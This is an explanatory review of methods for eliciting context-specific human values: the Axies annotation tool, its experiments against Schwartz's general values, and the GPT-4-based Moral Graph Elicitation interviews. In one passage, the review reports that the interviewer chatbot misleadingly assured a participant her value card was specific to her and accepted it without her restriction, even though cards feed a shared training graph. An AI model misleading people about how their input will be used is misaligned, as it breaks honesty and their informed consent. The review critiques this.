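The numerator is the sum of the vectors for the name and the keywords. The double bars stand for length, so the division gives a vector of length 1 that points the same way as the sum. For a value named "mental health" with the keywords "loneliness", "quality of life" and "stress", the software adds four vectors, only one of which comes from the name. An annotator who keeps adding keywords about loneliness therefore turns the vector towards loneliness, whatever the value's name.

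The software then selects opinions by farthest-first traversal. For each unread opinion, it stores the distance to the nearest item that the annotator can be assumed to know about, which may be an opinion that someone in the group has already seen or a value on the annotator's own list.

1. At the start there is nothing to compare the opinions with, so every stored distance is infinite and the software picks an opinion at random.
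2. The annotator reads it and adds a value, changes an existing one or does nothing.
3. The software measures how far each unread opinion lies from the one just read, and from any value that the annotator has just added or changed. If one of these distances is smaller than the stored one, it becomes the new stored distance.
4. The unread opinion with the largest stored distance comes next. If there is a tie, the software picks at random.

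As a small example, suppose that angles on a flat surface represent opinions and values. An annotator has read one opinion, at 0 degrees, and noted one value, at 40 degrees. The annotator has three opinions left to read.

| Unread opinion | Angle to the opinion at 0° | Angle to the value at 40° | Angle to the nearest neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At 20° | 20° | 20° | 20° |
| At 70° | 70° | 30° | 30° |
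| At 90° | 90° | 50° | 50° |

The annotator sees the opinion at 90 degrees next. If it prompts no new value, the opinion at 70 degrees now has a neighbour only 20 degrees away. It ties with the opinion at 20 degrees, and the software picks one of the two at random. If the annotator instead adds a value at 80 degrees, the opinion at 70 degrees is only 10 degrees from that value, so the one at 20 degrees comes next. (Axies uses cosine distances instead of angles. In the table, the distances to the nearest neighbour would be 0.06, 0.13 and 0.36, which gives the same order.)

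A single run of the procedure serves the whole group, which reduces the overlap between what its members read.

This is a sensible way to look for values because a concern that only one resident raised can come up as early as one that thousands share, as long as its wording is distinctive. However, the finished list doesn't show how common each value is.

However, differences in wording are only a rough guide to differences in values. Two people can support nursing home visits in almost the same words, one because she worries about the residents' mental health and the other because she thinks families should decide for themselves. Once an annotator has read the first person's sentence, the software will give the second a low priority. Farthest-first selection also favours unusual sentences. Jokes, rants and bad translations may lie far from everything else, and so reach the annotators early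 and use up their time.

Liscio and colleagues leave it to future work to compare Axies with a version without the AI components, so their study can't show how much the ordering helps. The ordering may also matter less now that newer language models can process far more of a collection than three people can read, and can suggest values themselves.

### From an opinion to a value

When an annotator names a new value, the software uses a separate set of word vectors to suggest five similar words as keywords. Ordinary word vectors often place opposites such as "safe" and "dangerous" close together, because the words appear in similar sentences, so the researchers chose vectors trained to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. The suggestions still reflect general usage, and an annotator who accepts them without much thought could make a value less specific to its context.

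Annotators decide when to stop. Liscio and colleagues advise them to continue until several new opinions in a row leave the list unchanged, a point that qualitative researchers call saturation. An on-screen chart has one bar for each opinion. The bar's length shows the distance at which the software fetched the opinion, and its colour shows what the annotator did in response.

If an annotator reads many opinions in a row without finding a new value, that is stronger evidence of a complete list than it would be in a random sample, because the software is still choosing the least familiar opinions left. But the annotator may also be tired or bored after an hour of reading, which would look much the same on the chart.

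Annotators can also reverse the search and fetch the unread opinions most similar to a given value. This refinement step helps when a value is still vague. In the energy context, a few more comments about turbines might clarify whether "landscape" means the view, the birds or the character of the village. The step also gives some protection against the nursing home problem, because it can retrieve opinions that the software skipped because they resembled earlier ones.

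Annotators, not the software, interpret each opinion. They have to infer the value, which may not be stated in the text, and their own outlook affects what they infer. From the remark about keeping the economy going, one annotator may infer economic prosperity, while another may infer a sense of duty, since the writer wanted people who were immune to go back to normal life, presumably including work.

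The annotators in the trial were four graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers, all working on topics related to values. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, a longer paper on the same method, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues add that the annotators were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35 years old. How far a more varied group would have produced different lists remains to be studied. Six young academics probably know more about being stuck at home in a small flat than about what a visit means to an 85-year-old in a nursing home.

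### Merging the lists

The six annotators formed two groups of three, each with two computer scientists and one person with a background in technology and policy. Each group made one value list for Covid-19 and one for energy.

In the second phase, consolidation, a group pools its members' lists and reduces them to one. The annotators had noted about 11 values each for Covid-19, so a group would start with about 33 values, or 528 possible pairs. Comparing them all would be exhausting, especially as every merger produces a new value to compare with the rest. The software therefore presents one pair at a time, starting with the two values whose vectors are most similar. These are the most likely duplicates, and each merger shortens the list.

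The annotators who came up with the two values explain them to the others, and can call up the opinions that prompted them. The group then does one of three things:

- It merges the values if they are the same idea, under one of the existing names or a new one.
- It keeps both but changes their names or keywords if they are different ideas and the difference isn't clear.
- It leaves them alone if the difference is already clear, and the software doesn't present that pair again.

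Suppose one member has noted "loneliness" and another "mental health". They would probably merge these quickly. "Prosperity" and "financial security" would need more discussion, since one person may mean economic growth and the other being able to pay the rent.

The ordering worked less well here than the researchers had hoped. In the paper on the platform, Liscio and colleagues report that annotators often took no action on a suggested pair, and sometimes abandoned the suggestions and chose pairs by hand. They suspect this is partly because of how keywords affect a value's vector. That seems plausible, because two quite different values can share keywords such as "stability", and the formula will then place them close together.

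The group uses a chart like the one for exploration to help decide when the list is good enough. It then checks each value against five of Schwartz's six features of values, leaving out the claim that values apply across situations.

Last of all, the group writes a defining goal for each value, which states what someone who holds that value in this context wants. Leaving this until the end saves the annotators from writing goals for values that later disappear in a merger. Two finished entries from the Covid-19 lists look like this:

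| Name | Keywords | Defining goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | Loneliness, quality of life, stress | To protect and improve one's emotional and psychological well-being |
| Economic prosperity | Economy, stability, bankruptcy | To be able to pay for what one needs |

The entry for mental health is clear, but the one for economic prosperity is less so. Its name suggests wealth, its keywords suggest the state of the economy, and its goal is about a person's own ability to pay the bills. The participant who wanted someone to keep the economy going may have cared about all of these or only one. If an official later asks residents how much they value economic prosperity, whether they read the name or the goal will affect their answers.

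Some entries have a larger mismatch. One of the energy lists contains "distrust", with the goal that governments and large companies should not be in charge of solving problems for citizens. The concern is recognisable, but "distrust" is an attitude towards institutions, and "self-reliance" or "local control" would have expressed the ideal behind it. The other energy list contains "inevitability", which is hard to recognise as a desirable goal. Both names passed the final check against Schwartz's features, so the check either isn't very strict or depends heavily on how the group understands it.

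The method can also lose values. According to TU Delft, participants in the Covid-19 consultation wanted any relaxation to lead to unity and not division. They feared that solidarity would vanish if the Cabinet lifted restrictions only for one group, such as people up to 25 or those in the north of the country. Neither Covid-19 list has an entry called unity or solidarity. The concern may come under fairness, equality or "belonging to a group", which are on the lists, and that might be good enough. Or it may have been lost because no annotator read a clear example, or because a group merged it into another value. A record of every merger would at least let someone check whether a merger removed it.

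### The web platform

The annotators did all this on a website that the researchers built. It shows one opinion at a time, alongside the annotator's list and the progress chart. Annotators can add or delete values and keywords at any time, and can leave and return without losing anything, so they don't all have to work at the same time. The site also works on a phone.

Liscio and colleagues have published their code, data and study protocols. Anyone can load a different collection of opinions into the software as a simple data file, and another team could use the same Dutch opinions to see what list it gets. The researchers would also like to see an open repository of value lists, where designers could look up values for contexts similar to their own. This would save effort, but a designer who borrowed a list would also inherit any omissions in it and the outlook of its annotators.

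### Participants without a say in the list

The people who wrote the opinions take no part in making the list. They gave advice on nursing homes or energy policy, and a few strangers later decided which values their remarks expressed. In the workshops on research with language models, participants could object when a colleague misunderstood them, but a resident of Súdwest-Fryslân whose complaint about turbines ended up under "distrust" would never find out. Liscio and colleagues describe a finished list as applicable to the people who wrote the opinions, but the procedure has no step for checking this with them.

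The method doesn't require this distance. Liscio and colleagues mention citizens and policy makers as possible annotators, and designed the platform so that people with no knowledge of AI could use it. A municipality could recruit three residents to make their own list and compare it with its officials' list. Three residents can't speak for 1,376 participants, but they would understand local references, such as which dike people mean when they write about the view.

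It would be easier still to send a draft list to everyone who took part and ask whether it includes their reasons. Liscio and colleagues suggest going through exploration and consolidation several times, with feedback from evaluations in between. The participants could supply some of that feedback. In the trial, the annotators went through the steps only once.

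## How the Axies lists were tested against general values

Making a value list with Axies takes three people about three hours each, while Schwartz's ten general values are ready to use. Liscio and colleagues ran three experiments with 80 people to find out what benefits the extra work brings. Six annotators made the lists, two people with a background in policy judged how useful each value would be, and 72 paid crowd workers rated the values and applied them to opinions.

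In 2021, Liscio and colleagues tested the Axies lists with 60 people but did not compare them with a general list. For a longer 2022 paper, they added Schwartz's values as the general list, recruited 20 more crowd workers and asked the same two policy raters to start again. They wanted to know whether Axies values are more specific to their context than Schwartz's, whether people understand them, whether different groups arrive at the same ones, how they relate to Schwartz's, and which kind is easier to apply.

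### The four lists

Each of the two groups of three annotators made one list per context. Annotators first read opinions individually (exploration), which took just under 70 minutes on average. Each group then merged its members' lists (consolidation), which took between 105 and 120 minutes. A finished list therefore took about nine person-hours, not counting the consultation that supplied the opinions.

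| List | Time to consolidate | Values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covid-19, group 1 | 105 minutes | Autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being |
| Covid-19, group 2 | 115 minutes | Acceptance of misbehaviour, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
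| Energy, group 1 | 110 minutes | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability |
| Energy, group 2 | 120 minutes | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organisational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

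Annotators working alone noted about 13 values each for energy (standard deviation 5.2) and about 11 for Covid-19 (standard deviation 2.6). Some people evidently divided the energy debate much more finely than others. The groups still finished with 14 and 13 energy values, so discussion seems to have evened out these differences.

### Usefulness to a policy maker

To test specificity, Liscio and colleagues asked two graduate students with a background in technology and policy making, whom they call policy experts, to rate 57 entries, 47 from the Axies lists and ten from Schwartz. The values appeared in random order, each with its name, keywords and defining goal. The raters imagined being a policy maker and rated their agreement with the statement "knowing citizens' preferences about value v would help me in making a policy decision". They did this once for Covid-19 and once for energy, from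 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The intra-class correlation measures how well two raters' scores match by comparing the variation between the items with the variation due to the raters' disagreements. It is 1 when the raters give identical scores. After the first round it was 0.68. The raters then discussed the concepts they had understood differently and rated everything again on their own, which raised it to 0.74, just short of what researchers conventionally call excellent. In 2021 the same two people had reached 0.77 and then 0.91 without Schwartz's values. A rise after discussion is hard to interpret, because the raters may have understood the task better or simply persuaded each other.

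The comparison between lists uses Cliff's delta, which measures how often scores in one group exceed scores in another, minus how often they fall below them. Suppose two local values score 5 and 4, and two general values score 4 and 2. Of the four possible pairs, the local value scores higher in three and ties in one, so Cliff's delta is (3 − 0) / 4 = 0.75. A delta of 1 means that every score in the first group is higher than every score in the second, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means that neither group scores higher more often. Liscio and colleagues treat an absolute value below 0.147 as negligible, below 0.33 as small, below 0.474 as medium, and anything else as large.

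| Policy context | Comparison (a positive delta favours the first list) | Cliff's delta | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covid-19 | Covid-19 values and energy values | 0.82 | 0.001 |
| Covid-19 | Covid-19 values and Schwartz's values | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Covid-19 | Energy values and Schwartz's values | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Energy | Energy values and Covid-19 values | 0.85 | 0.001 |
| Energy | Energy values and Schwartz's values | 0.92 | 0.001 |
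| Energy | Covid-19 values and Schwartz's values | 0.07 | 0.74 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the lists didn't really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant below 0.05. These figures include a correction for making several comparisons at once.)

The raters found the local lists more useful than Schwartz's values in both contexts, and the difference was larger for energy. For an energy decision, they found Schwartz's values about as useful as values that other people had derived from opinions about a pandemic. Schwartz's list did better for Covid-19, probably because the lockdown affected so much of ordinary life that broad values such as security were obviously relevant. The case for a local list therefore looks stronger when the subject is narrow.

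Some individual values did badly. Control, from a Covid-19 list, averaged below 3 for Covid-19 and above 3 for energy, the reverse of what a context-specific value should do. Representation, technological innovation and equal opportunities averaged below 3 for energy, the context they came from. Liscio and colleagues suspect that these names are too broad and need refinement. Fairness appears on one list for each context, and both times it scored above 3 in the other context. Equality, inevitability and distrust also scored above 3 in the other context. Inevitability's high score is odd, because it is hard to recognise as a value, but the raters were judging only whether knowing about it would help a policy maker.

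The ratings of individual values were also unstable. In 2021, the two raters scored care below 3 for Covid-19 but not control, and a year later they scored control below 3 but not care. Only representation scored below 3 in its own context both times. The difference between whole lists is much more dependable. In 2021, the Covid-19 values scored higher for Covid-19 than for energy (delta 0.88), and the energy values scored higher for energy (delta −0.82). An official could reasonably use such ratings to choose between lists, but removing a value because of one low score would be a mistake.

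Two raters are very few, and the p-values don't make up for this because the tests treat the values, not the raters, as the sample. The tests indicate whether the difference is likely to hold for other values of these kinds, as judged by the same two people, but not whether other policy makers would agree. Also, neither rater was making policy for a municipality.

Liscio and colleagues concealed which list each value came from, but the origin of a value like "energy independence" is easy to guess. The raters had also seen the Axies values in 2021, so any value they didn't remember was probably one of Schwartz's. Any opinion they had about general values could therefore have affected their scores. This bias probably doesn't explain all of the difference for energy, where the effect sizes are large, but it might explain some of the narrower win in the Covid-19 context.

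### Clarity and distinctness

The crowd workers came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They had to be fluent in English and have a good record on earlier tasks, and most lived in Europe. Of the 115 who finished, Liscio and colleagues kept the 72 who passed their attention checks, using criteria they had set before looking at the answers. Each worker saw only one list. Of the 20 who saw Schwartz's values, 10 worked with the Covid-19 context and 10 with the energy context.

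For every value on the list, workers said how far they agreed that "The concept described by the value is clear", again from 1 to 5. At least ten people rated each value. Of the 47 Axies values, 38 averaged 4 or more, and only distrust averaged below 3. Liscio and colleagues suggest that people couldn't see how the name "distrust" related to the value's goal.

Schwartz's values scored highest on clarity. They scored much higher than the energy values (Cliff's delta = 0.74, p = 0.001), but their lead over the Covid-19 values wasn't significant (delta = 0.37, p = 0.13). The Covid-19 values were clearer than the energy values (delta = 0.44, p = 0.02).

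These deltas can make the energy list seem worse than it was, because Cliff's delta counts how often one score is higher than another and ignores by how much. The Covid-19 values averaged 4.41 and the energy values 4.11, a gap of only 0.3 points, and people generally found the values in both lists clear.

Liscio and colleagues offer two explanations for the order. The first is that psychologists have spent years refining Schwartz's definitions, whereas the annotators wrote theirs at the end of a two-hour meeting. The second is that the workers were living through the pandemic when they read about Covid-19, while "energy independence" is a specialised idea to most people. The workers were a reasonable stand-in for laypeople in general, but the people a municipality would ask know more about the subject. A resident of Súdwest-Fryslân who had just taken part in the energy consultation might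 have found the term clear, so the test may underrate the energy lists.

Workers also judged pairs of values from the same list by saying how far they agreed that "The two value concepts are distinguishable". Three people rated each pair. No pair averaged 1, the lowest possible score, but some did fall below 3, the middle of the scale:

| List | Pairs of values | Pairs averaging below 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
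| Covid-19, both groups | 91 | 14.3% |
| Energy, both groups | 169 | 22.5% |
| Schwartz | 45 | 11.1% |

An overall test found some difference among the three (p = 0.03), but none of the pairwise comparisons was significant. The largest delta was 0.21, favouring Schwartz's values over the energy values.

As far as anyone knows, the workers had never seen Schwartz's circle, yet their ratings fit it. They gave conformity and tradition, which share a wedge, an average of 1.67, and gave self-direction and conformity, which conflict, a 5. This suggests they took the task seriously. It also means that a low score isn't always a fault, because two neighbouring values can be hard to tell apart and still both be worth having. Liscio and colleagues suspect that context-specific values form a continuum too, and would like to draw one for each context, much as Schwartz did. Near-duplicates are still a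 practical problem in a consultation, because if residents can't tell "regional benefits" from "equal opportunities", their answers about which matters more will mean very little.

### Agreement between the two groups

If two groups read opinions from the same consultation and identify different values, the list depends on who made it. Liscio and colleagues tested this indirectly by having crowd workers label 100 randomly chosen opinions from each consultation. Workers could assign each opinion one or more values from a list or mark it as expressing no value. Three workers labelled each opinion with each list, and a value counted as present if at least two of them chose it.

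Each value then has a set of opinions attached to it, and Jaccard similarity measures how far two such sets overlap. It is the number of opinions in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(v₁, v₂) = |O₁ ∩ O₂| / |O₁ ∪ O₂|

Here O₁ and O₂ are the sets of opinions labelled with the values v₁ and v₂. Suppose workers label opinions 4, 11, 27 and 58 with "economic prosperity", from one list, and opinions 11, 27, 58, 63 and 90 with "economic security", from the other. The sets share three opinions and contain six different opinions in total, so the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. The score ranges from 0, for sets with no opinions in common, to 1, for identical sets.

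Every value had a similarity above zero with at least one value on the other list for the same context. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the lists are consistent, though not identical. Some matches are obvious from the names, such as economic prosperity and economic security. Others have different names but similar meanings. For example, "planning for rainy days" and "technical reliability" both concern preparation for unforeseen circumstances. Fairness on one energy list corresponds to two values on the other, equal opportunities and regional benefits.

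Two values count as associated if their similarity is above zero, which is a very low threshold. Suppose workers attach "feasibility" to opinions 11, 35, 44, 71, 82 and 96. It shares only opinion 11 with economic security, so their similarity is 1/10, but they still count as associated. Workers could also choose several values for one opinion, so a comment that mentions both money and practicality is enough to connect two quite different ideas.

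This criterion is easy to meet, and Schwartz's ten general values met it in 39 of 40 comparisons. When other workers labelled the same opinions with his values, each one overlapped with at least one value on every Axies list for the same context, except conformity on the second group's energy list. If overlap above zero shows that two Axies lists agree, it shows almost as well that Schwartz's list agrees with them, which would undermine the reason for making local lists.

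Reading the lists side by side is more informative. Both Covid-19 lists cover health, money, fairness or equality, enjoyment and autonomy, and both energy lists cover community, landscape, innovation and local benefits. But only one energy list includes energy independence, and only the other includes the free market. A municipality that adopted the second list would not ask its residents how much they care about producing their own energy, even though the first group listed this as a value.

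Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that two groups can't be expected to produce identical lists from a task that involves so much judgement. Combining the lists would recover the missing values but also produce more duplicates. The two groups also had deliberately similar backgrounds. Groups that differed more in age or occupation would probably have agreed less, so this level of agreement is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

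### The relationship to Schwartz's values

From the same labels, Liscio and colleagues found that the overlaps between Schwartz's general values and the local ones were mostly weak, and that some general values had almost none. Achievement and conformity matched almost nothing on the Covid-19 lists, and stimulation and tradition matched almost nothing on the energy lists. But self-direction and universalism each corresponded to several local values on both energy lists, as did security and benevolence on the first group's Covid-19 list.

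Advocates of local lists would predict roughly this result. A narrow subject makes only a few general values relevant, and people then need finer distinctions within those few. Universalism, for instance, includes both protecting nature and justice for all people. A resident who opposes turbines to protect birds and one who wants poorer households to pay less for energy could both receive that label, although they might disagree about what the municipality should build.

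Schwartz's conformity and the conformity on the second group's Covid-19 list share a name, but there was negligible overlap between the opinions they were applied to. The annotators may have meant something narrower by the word, such as compliance with the lockdown rules, and workers who saw the annotators' definition applied it accordingly. This would support the claim that a context-specific value needs its own definition even when it has a familiar name.

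The weak relationships between the lists may, however, partly reflect poor agreement about Schwartz's values instead of a real difference in meaning. For example, if workers disagreed about where Schwartz's conformity applied, few opinions would have received that label from two out of three people, and a set of only one or two opinions can't overlap much with any other set. Liscio and colleagues ran no statistical tests on either the relationships between the lists or the consistency between groups, and say that better experiments are needed to confirm both findings.

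### Applying the lists to opinions

The most practical test compared how usable the lists were. Workers applied Axies values to the opinions more often than Schwartz's values. The effect was medium in size for both Covid-19 (Cliff's delta = 0.43) and energy (0.36), and both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The energy lists had 14 and 13 values and Schwartz's had ten, so workers with an energy list had more to choose from. That can't explain the result for Covid-19, where the lists had 11 and nine. Frequent use also isn't good in itself, because people can attach a vague value like "support" to almost anything. It matters more whether different people attach the same value to the same opinion.

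Liscio and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, a form of inter-rater reliability for categories and more than two raters:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the proportion of pairs of workers who agree, and Pₑ is the proportion that would agree by chance. Suppose workers decide that landscape preservation applies in 20% of their judgements. Two workers choosing at random at that rate would agree 68% of the time, because both would say yes in 4% of cases and no in 64%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. By the usual convention, this is only "fair" agreement, even though the workers agree 80% of the time.

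Agreement was higher for Axies values than for Schwartz's values in both contexts. The delta was 0.43 for Covid-19 (p = 0.02) and 0.39 for energy (p = 0.03), so both effects were again medium. Many Axies values reached fair agreement and a few reached substantial agreement, which conventionally begins at about 0.6. Agreement on Schwartz's values was poor on average, and only two reached fair agreement.

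So people found Schwartz's values at least as clear as the local ones, but had more trouble using them. Understanding a value is a different task from applying it. Most people understand what tradition means, but two sensible people could easily disagree about whether a complaint that turbines spoil the view from the dike is an expression of tradition. The decision is easier when "landscape preservation" is on the list. A developer who tests a list only by asking whether its definitions are clear could therefore choose one that poorly describes what people in a particular place talk about.

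Agreement was low for every list, though. Liscio and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, especially for untrained workers. They also point out that workers used some values only a few times, which makes kappa unreliable. Suppose that workers apply the value stimulation in two of their 300 judgements about the energy opinions. Kappa is about zero if those two judgements concern different opinions and about 0.5 if they concern the same one, so one worker's choice would move stimulation from poor to moderate agreement.

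This affects the comparison because a general list contains more values with little bearing on the context. Some of the poor agreement on Schwartz's values may come from values that hardly anyone used, rather than from popular ones that people interpreted differently. Either is a drawback for a municipality with thousands of comments to label, but it could fix the first by dropping the irrelevant values, without making its own list.

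Another weakness was how the workers were recruited. The 52 people who used the Axies lists had taken part in the 2021 study, and the 20 who used Schwartz's values joined afterwards. Workers therefore can't have been randomly assigned to a list, and the later group may have differed in other ways. The newcomers don't appear to have been less careful, since 20 of the 26 passed the attention checks, compared with 52 of the 89 people in the first round. The 2021 paper also words the clarity question differently ("How clear do you find the concept described by the value above?"), so the two groups may have answered slightly different questions. The conclusion of the 2022 paper says that "the same laypeople" found Schwartz's values clearer but applied Axies values with more agreement. But nobody worked with both kinds of list, so the study compares different groups of people and can't show which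 list any individual worker would have preferred.

Finally, the 100 test opinions came from the same consultations as the lists. The annotators had read only a small part of each collection, so few of the test opinions can have been familiar to them. But the test opinions answered the same questions about the same policy options and had been translated by the same software, which gives a list made from this material an advantage over one that psychologists designed for all of human life. The test is fair for a municipality that wants to analyse its own consultation, but less so for a developer who hopes to use the list on comments from somewhere else.

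### How far the results reach

Liscio and colleagues consider their findings on specificity, comprehensibility and application robust because they used suitable statistical tests and corrected for multiple comparisons. This claim seems right for the crowd workers' clarity ratings and fairly convincing for the labelling, but it is too strong for specificity. That finding depends entirely on two raters who, like the annotators, were young, highly educated residents of the Netherlands.

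The results also don't show why the local lists did better, because those lists differ from Schwartz's in both the values they include and how they define them. Testing a list with Schwartz's ten names and definitions rewritten for energy, in which security meant a reliable electricity supply, would have shown how much of the advantage comes from the definitions alone. If most of it does, a municipality could get much of the benefit in an afternoon and still compare itself with other places. Liscio and colleagues also acknowledge that they tried only one general list, and that another, such as Inglehart's or Hofstede's, might have performed differently.

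The experiments don't show that Axies is better than other ways of making a local list. All four lists came from annotators who used the software, so the software's contribution is unknown. Liscio and colleagues didn't test a rival method because, they argue, none has the same purpose. They say that most existing methods start from a given list and find out how individuals rank its values, and that the nearest exceptions aim at either a general list or individual preferences. This view of the alternatives is narrow, since a workshop with residents also produces a list of values for a context, and so would three people taking notes on 200 randomly chosen comments. Crowd workers could have rated those lists in the same way.

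None of the studies discussed here replicates these experiments or compares Axies lists with general values in a third context. Liscio's doctoral thesis, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), includes the study as its chapter on identifying values, then turns to how software can detect values in text and estimate people's priorities. The closest thing to a replication is the second round of specificity ratings, which used the same lists and the same two people.

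Liscio and colleagues have made the data and protocols of the 2021 study public, so repeating parts of it would not be difficult. The specificity ratings would be a good place to start because much of the argument depends on them and they came from the fewest people. Each rater took three hours, so a dozen municipal officials who work on energy could do the ratings in an afternoon.

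## Using language models to interview people and extract values from conversations

A researcher can interview only so many people, and three annotators using Axies can read perhaps 200 comments in an hour. Both jobs take much less human time with a language model, which can interview people about their values or extract values from text that already exists. A model that interviews people can push them towards an answer, but they can object during the conversation. Extracting values from existing text avoids that influence, but the writers usually never see the result and so can't object to it.

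| | Model as interviewer | Model as reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What goes in | A question about a particular situation, and one person's answers | Existing text, such as comments or chat logs |
| What the model does | Asks follow-up questions and drafts a statement of the person's value | Names the values it finds, after which software may group similar ones |
| What comes out | A value with a description, tied to the situation | Many short labels, which someone still has to reduce to a value list |
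| Who checks it | The person, before the interview ends | Usually researchers, on a sample |

In both cases the model has to come up with the values itself, and the results are harder to check than labels chosen from a fixed list.

### An interview that ends in a value card

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, introduced an interviewing method called Moral Graph Elicitation. They wanted a description of people's values that was precise enough to train a model on, and considered words like "justice" and "family" too vague for this. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open and look for somewhere intimate enough to talk. Only the second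 criterion is a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

Participants in the study chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. Participants then told a chatbot built on GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

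Participants usually begin with a slogan, a goal or a rule. The chatbot is instructed to ask what they pay attention to when they make similar choices. If that doesn't work, it can ask what good thing the rule protects, about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it and what that person would notice. Once it has several answers, it checks that these things matter to the participant for their own sake and drafts a value card, which the participant can edit.

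A value card has a title, a short instruction and a list of things to attend to, which give a developer much more to work with than a single word like "curiosity". The card "Igniting Curiosity" instructs ChatGPT to spark genuine curiosity in the user and help the user do the same for others. Its list includes moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions.

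Before a participant sees a new card, software compares it with those already collected. If GPT-4 classifies an existing card as expressing the same value, the participant sees that card instead and says how well it fits. This improves on Axies, where residents never learn how the annotators interpreted their remarks. In the study, 97% of participants reached a card, and 95% felt that the card they shared with others represented them well.

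The one complete transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues print shows how this check can fail. The participant began by calling abortion murder. After several questions about her faith, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone, and it largely repeated this when she refused again. She then agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

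The transcript contains no revised card with her restriction. The assurance was also misleading, because the cards go into a shared graph for training a model that other people will use. Klingefjord and colleagues nevertheless present the conversation as a success. A tired human interviewer might have made the same mistake, but one interviewer handled every participant in this study, so a recurring error could affect hundreds of interviews.

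### Voting on which value is wiser

Value cards alone don't determine which value a model should follow when two conflict. To decide, Klingefjord and colleagues ask which value is wiser in a given context. By their definition, a person considers value B wiser than value A if, after learning to choose by B, they no longer need A. For instance, B might clarify what was important about A or balance A against another concern. The researchers rejected a simple popularity vote because it would ignore context and favour average opinion over what people learn from experience.

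GPT-4 selects pairs of values that might be related in this way and writes a story about a fictional person who moves from one to the other. Each participant reads three such stories and says whether the person became wiser. If a majority of those asked say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second and label it with the context. Participants agreed, for example, that a parent dealing with a child's motivation becomes wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. Both are ways to build a sense of achievement, and igniting curiosity seemed the better one. Participants saw no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, which matter for different reasons.

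Together the arrows make up the moral graph. To find the leading values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, a formula developed for ranking web pages. In its standard form, the score of a value v is:

S(v) = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ S(u) / L(u)

N is the number of values and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The sum covers every value u that has an arrow to v, and L(u) is the number of arrows that leave u. Suppose there are three values, with one arrow from discipline to curiosity and another from curiosity to "shared projects". Discipline scores 0.05, curiosity 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.09, and shared projects 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.09 = 0.13. Curiosity and shared projects each have one arrow pointing to them, but shared projects scores higher because its arrow comes from a value that also has an arrow pointing to it.

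A value that few people named can therefore reach the top if others recognise it as wiser than their own. Klingefjord and colleagues looked for this in the abortion scenario. In 60 conversations, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the most common value in these was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank order as more people voted, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario, and only 22% of the 60 conversations led to it.

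The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 chooses the pairs people vote on and writes each story so that the change looks like a gain in wisdom. A story about a parent who learns that curiosity fades without discipline might also have won a majority. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people and that they don't know by how much. They could measure this by showing the two versions to different participants.

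### Results from 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle (a loop in which each value is supposedly wiser than the one before).

Participants liked the process, and 89.1% felt well represented. They later saw their own value alongside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. The method also scored higher than two comparison studies of 300 people each that used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. But people can feel well represented because a chatbot was polite, seemed interested in them and wrote them a flattering summary. None of these figures shows that a good human interviewer would have found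 the same values.

Another result bears on whether the values are context-specific. Participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and picked those they thought it would be wise to apply. They picked cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a success because they want values that carry over to new situations. The result is less welcome for someone who needs a list for one setting, since it suggests that a value from a conversation about homework would do equally well for a conversation about abortion. However, the test made this result more likely, because software had already chosen the six cards closest in meaning to the participant's own value, so a card from another scenario appeared only if it was fairly relevant.

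The interview also asks people what they would pay attention to themselves, although a language model will act on the answer. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the best values for an AI therapist may differ from those for a human one. They left training a model to later work, and in 2024 they were preparing one with a larger graph to see whether users would prefer it.

### Role-playing games and a model as anthropologist

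De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, agree that people struggle to put their values into words, but they would rather watch people make decisions than question them. They work in requirements engineering, the part of software development that establishes what a system has to do. Like Schwartz, they expect conflicts to reveal people's values, but they draw on anthropology to argue that people also partly form their values by dealing with those conflicts.

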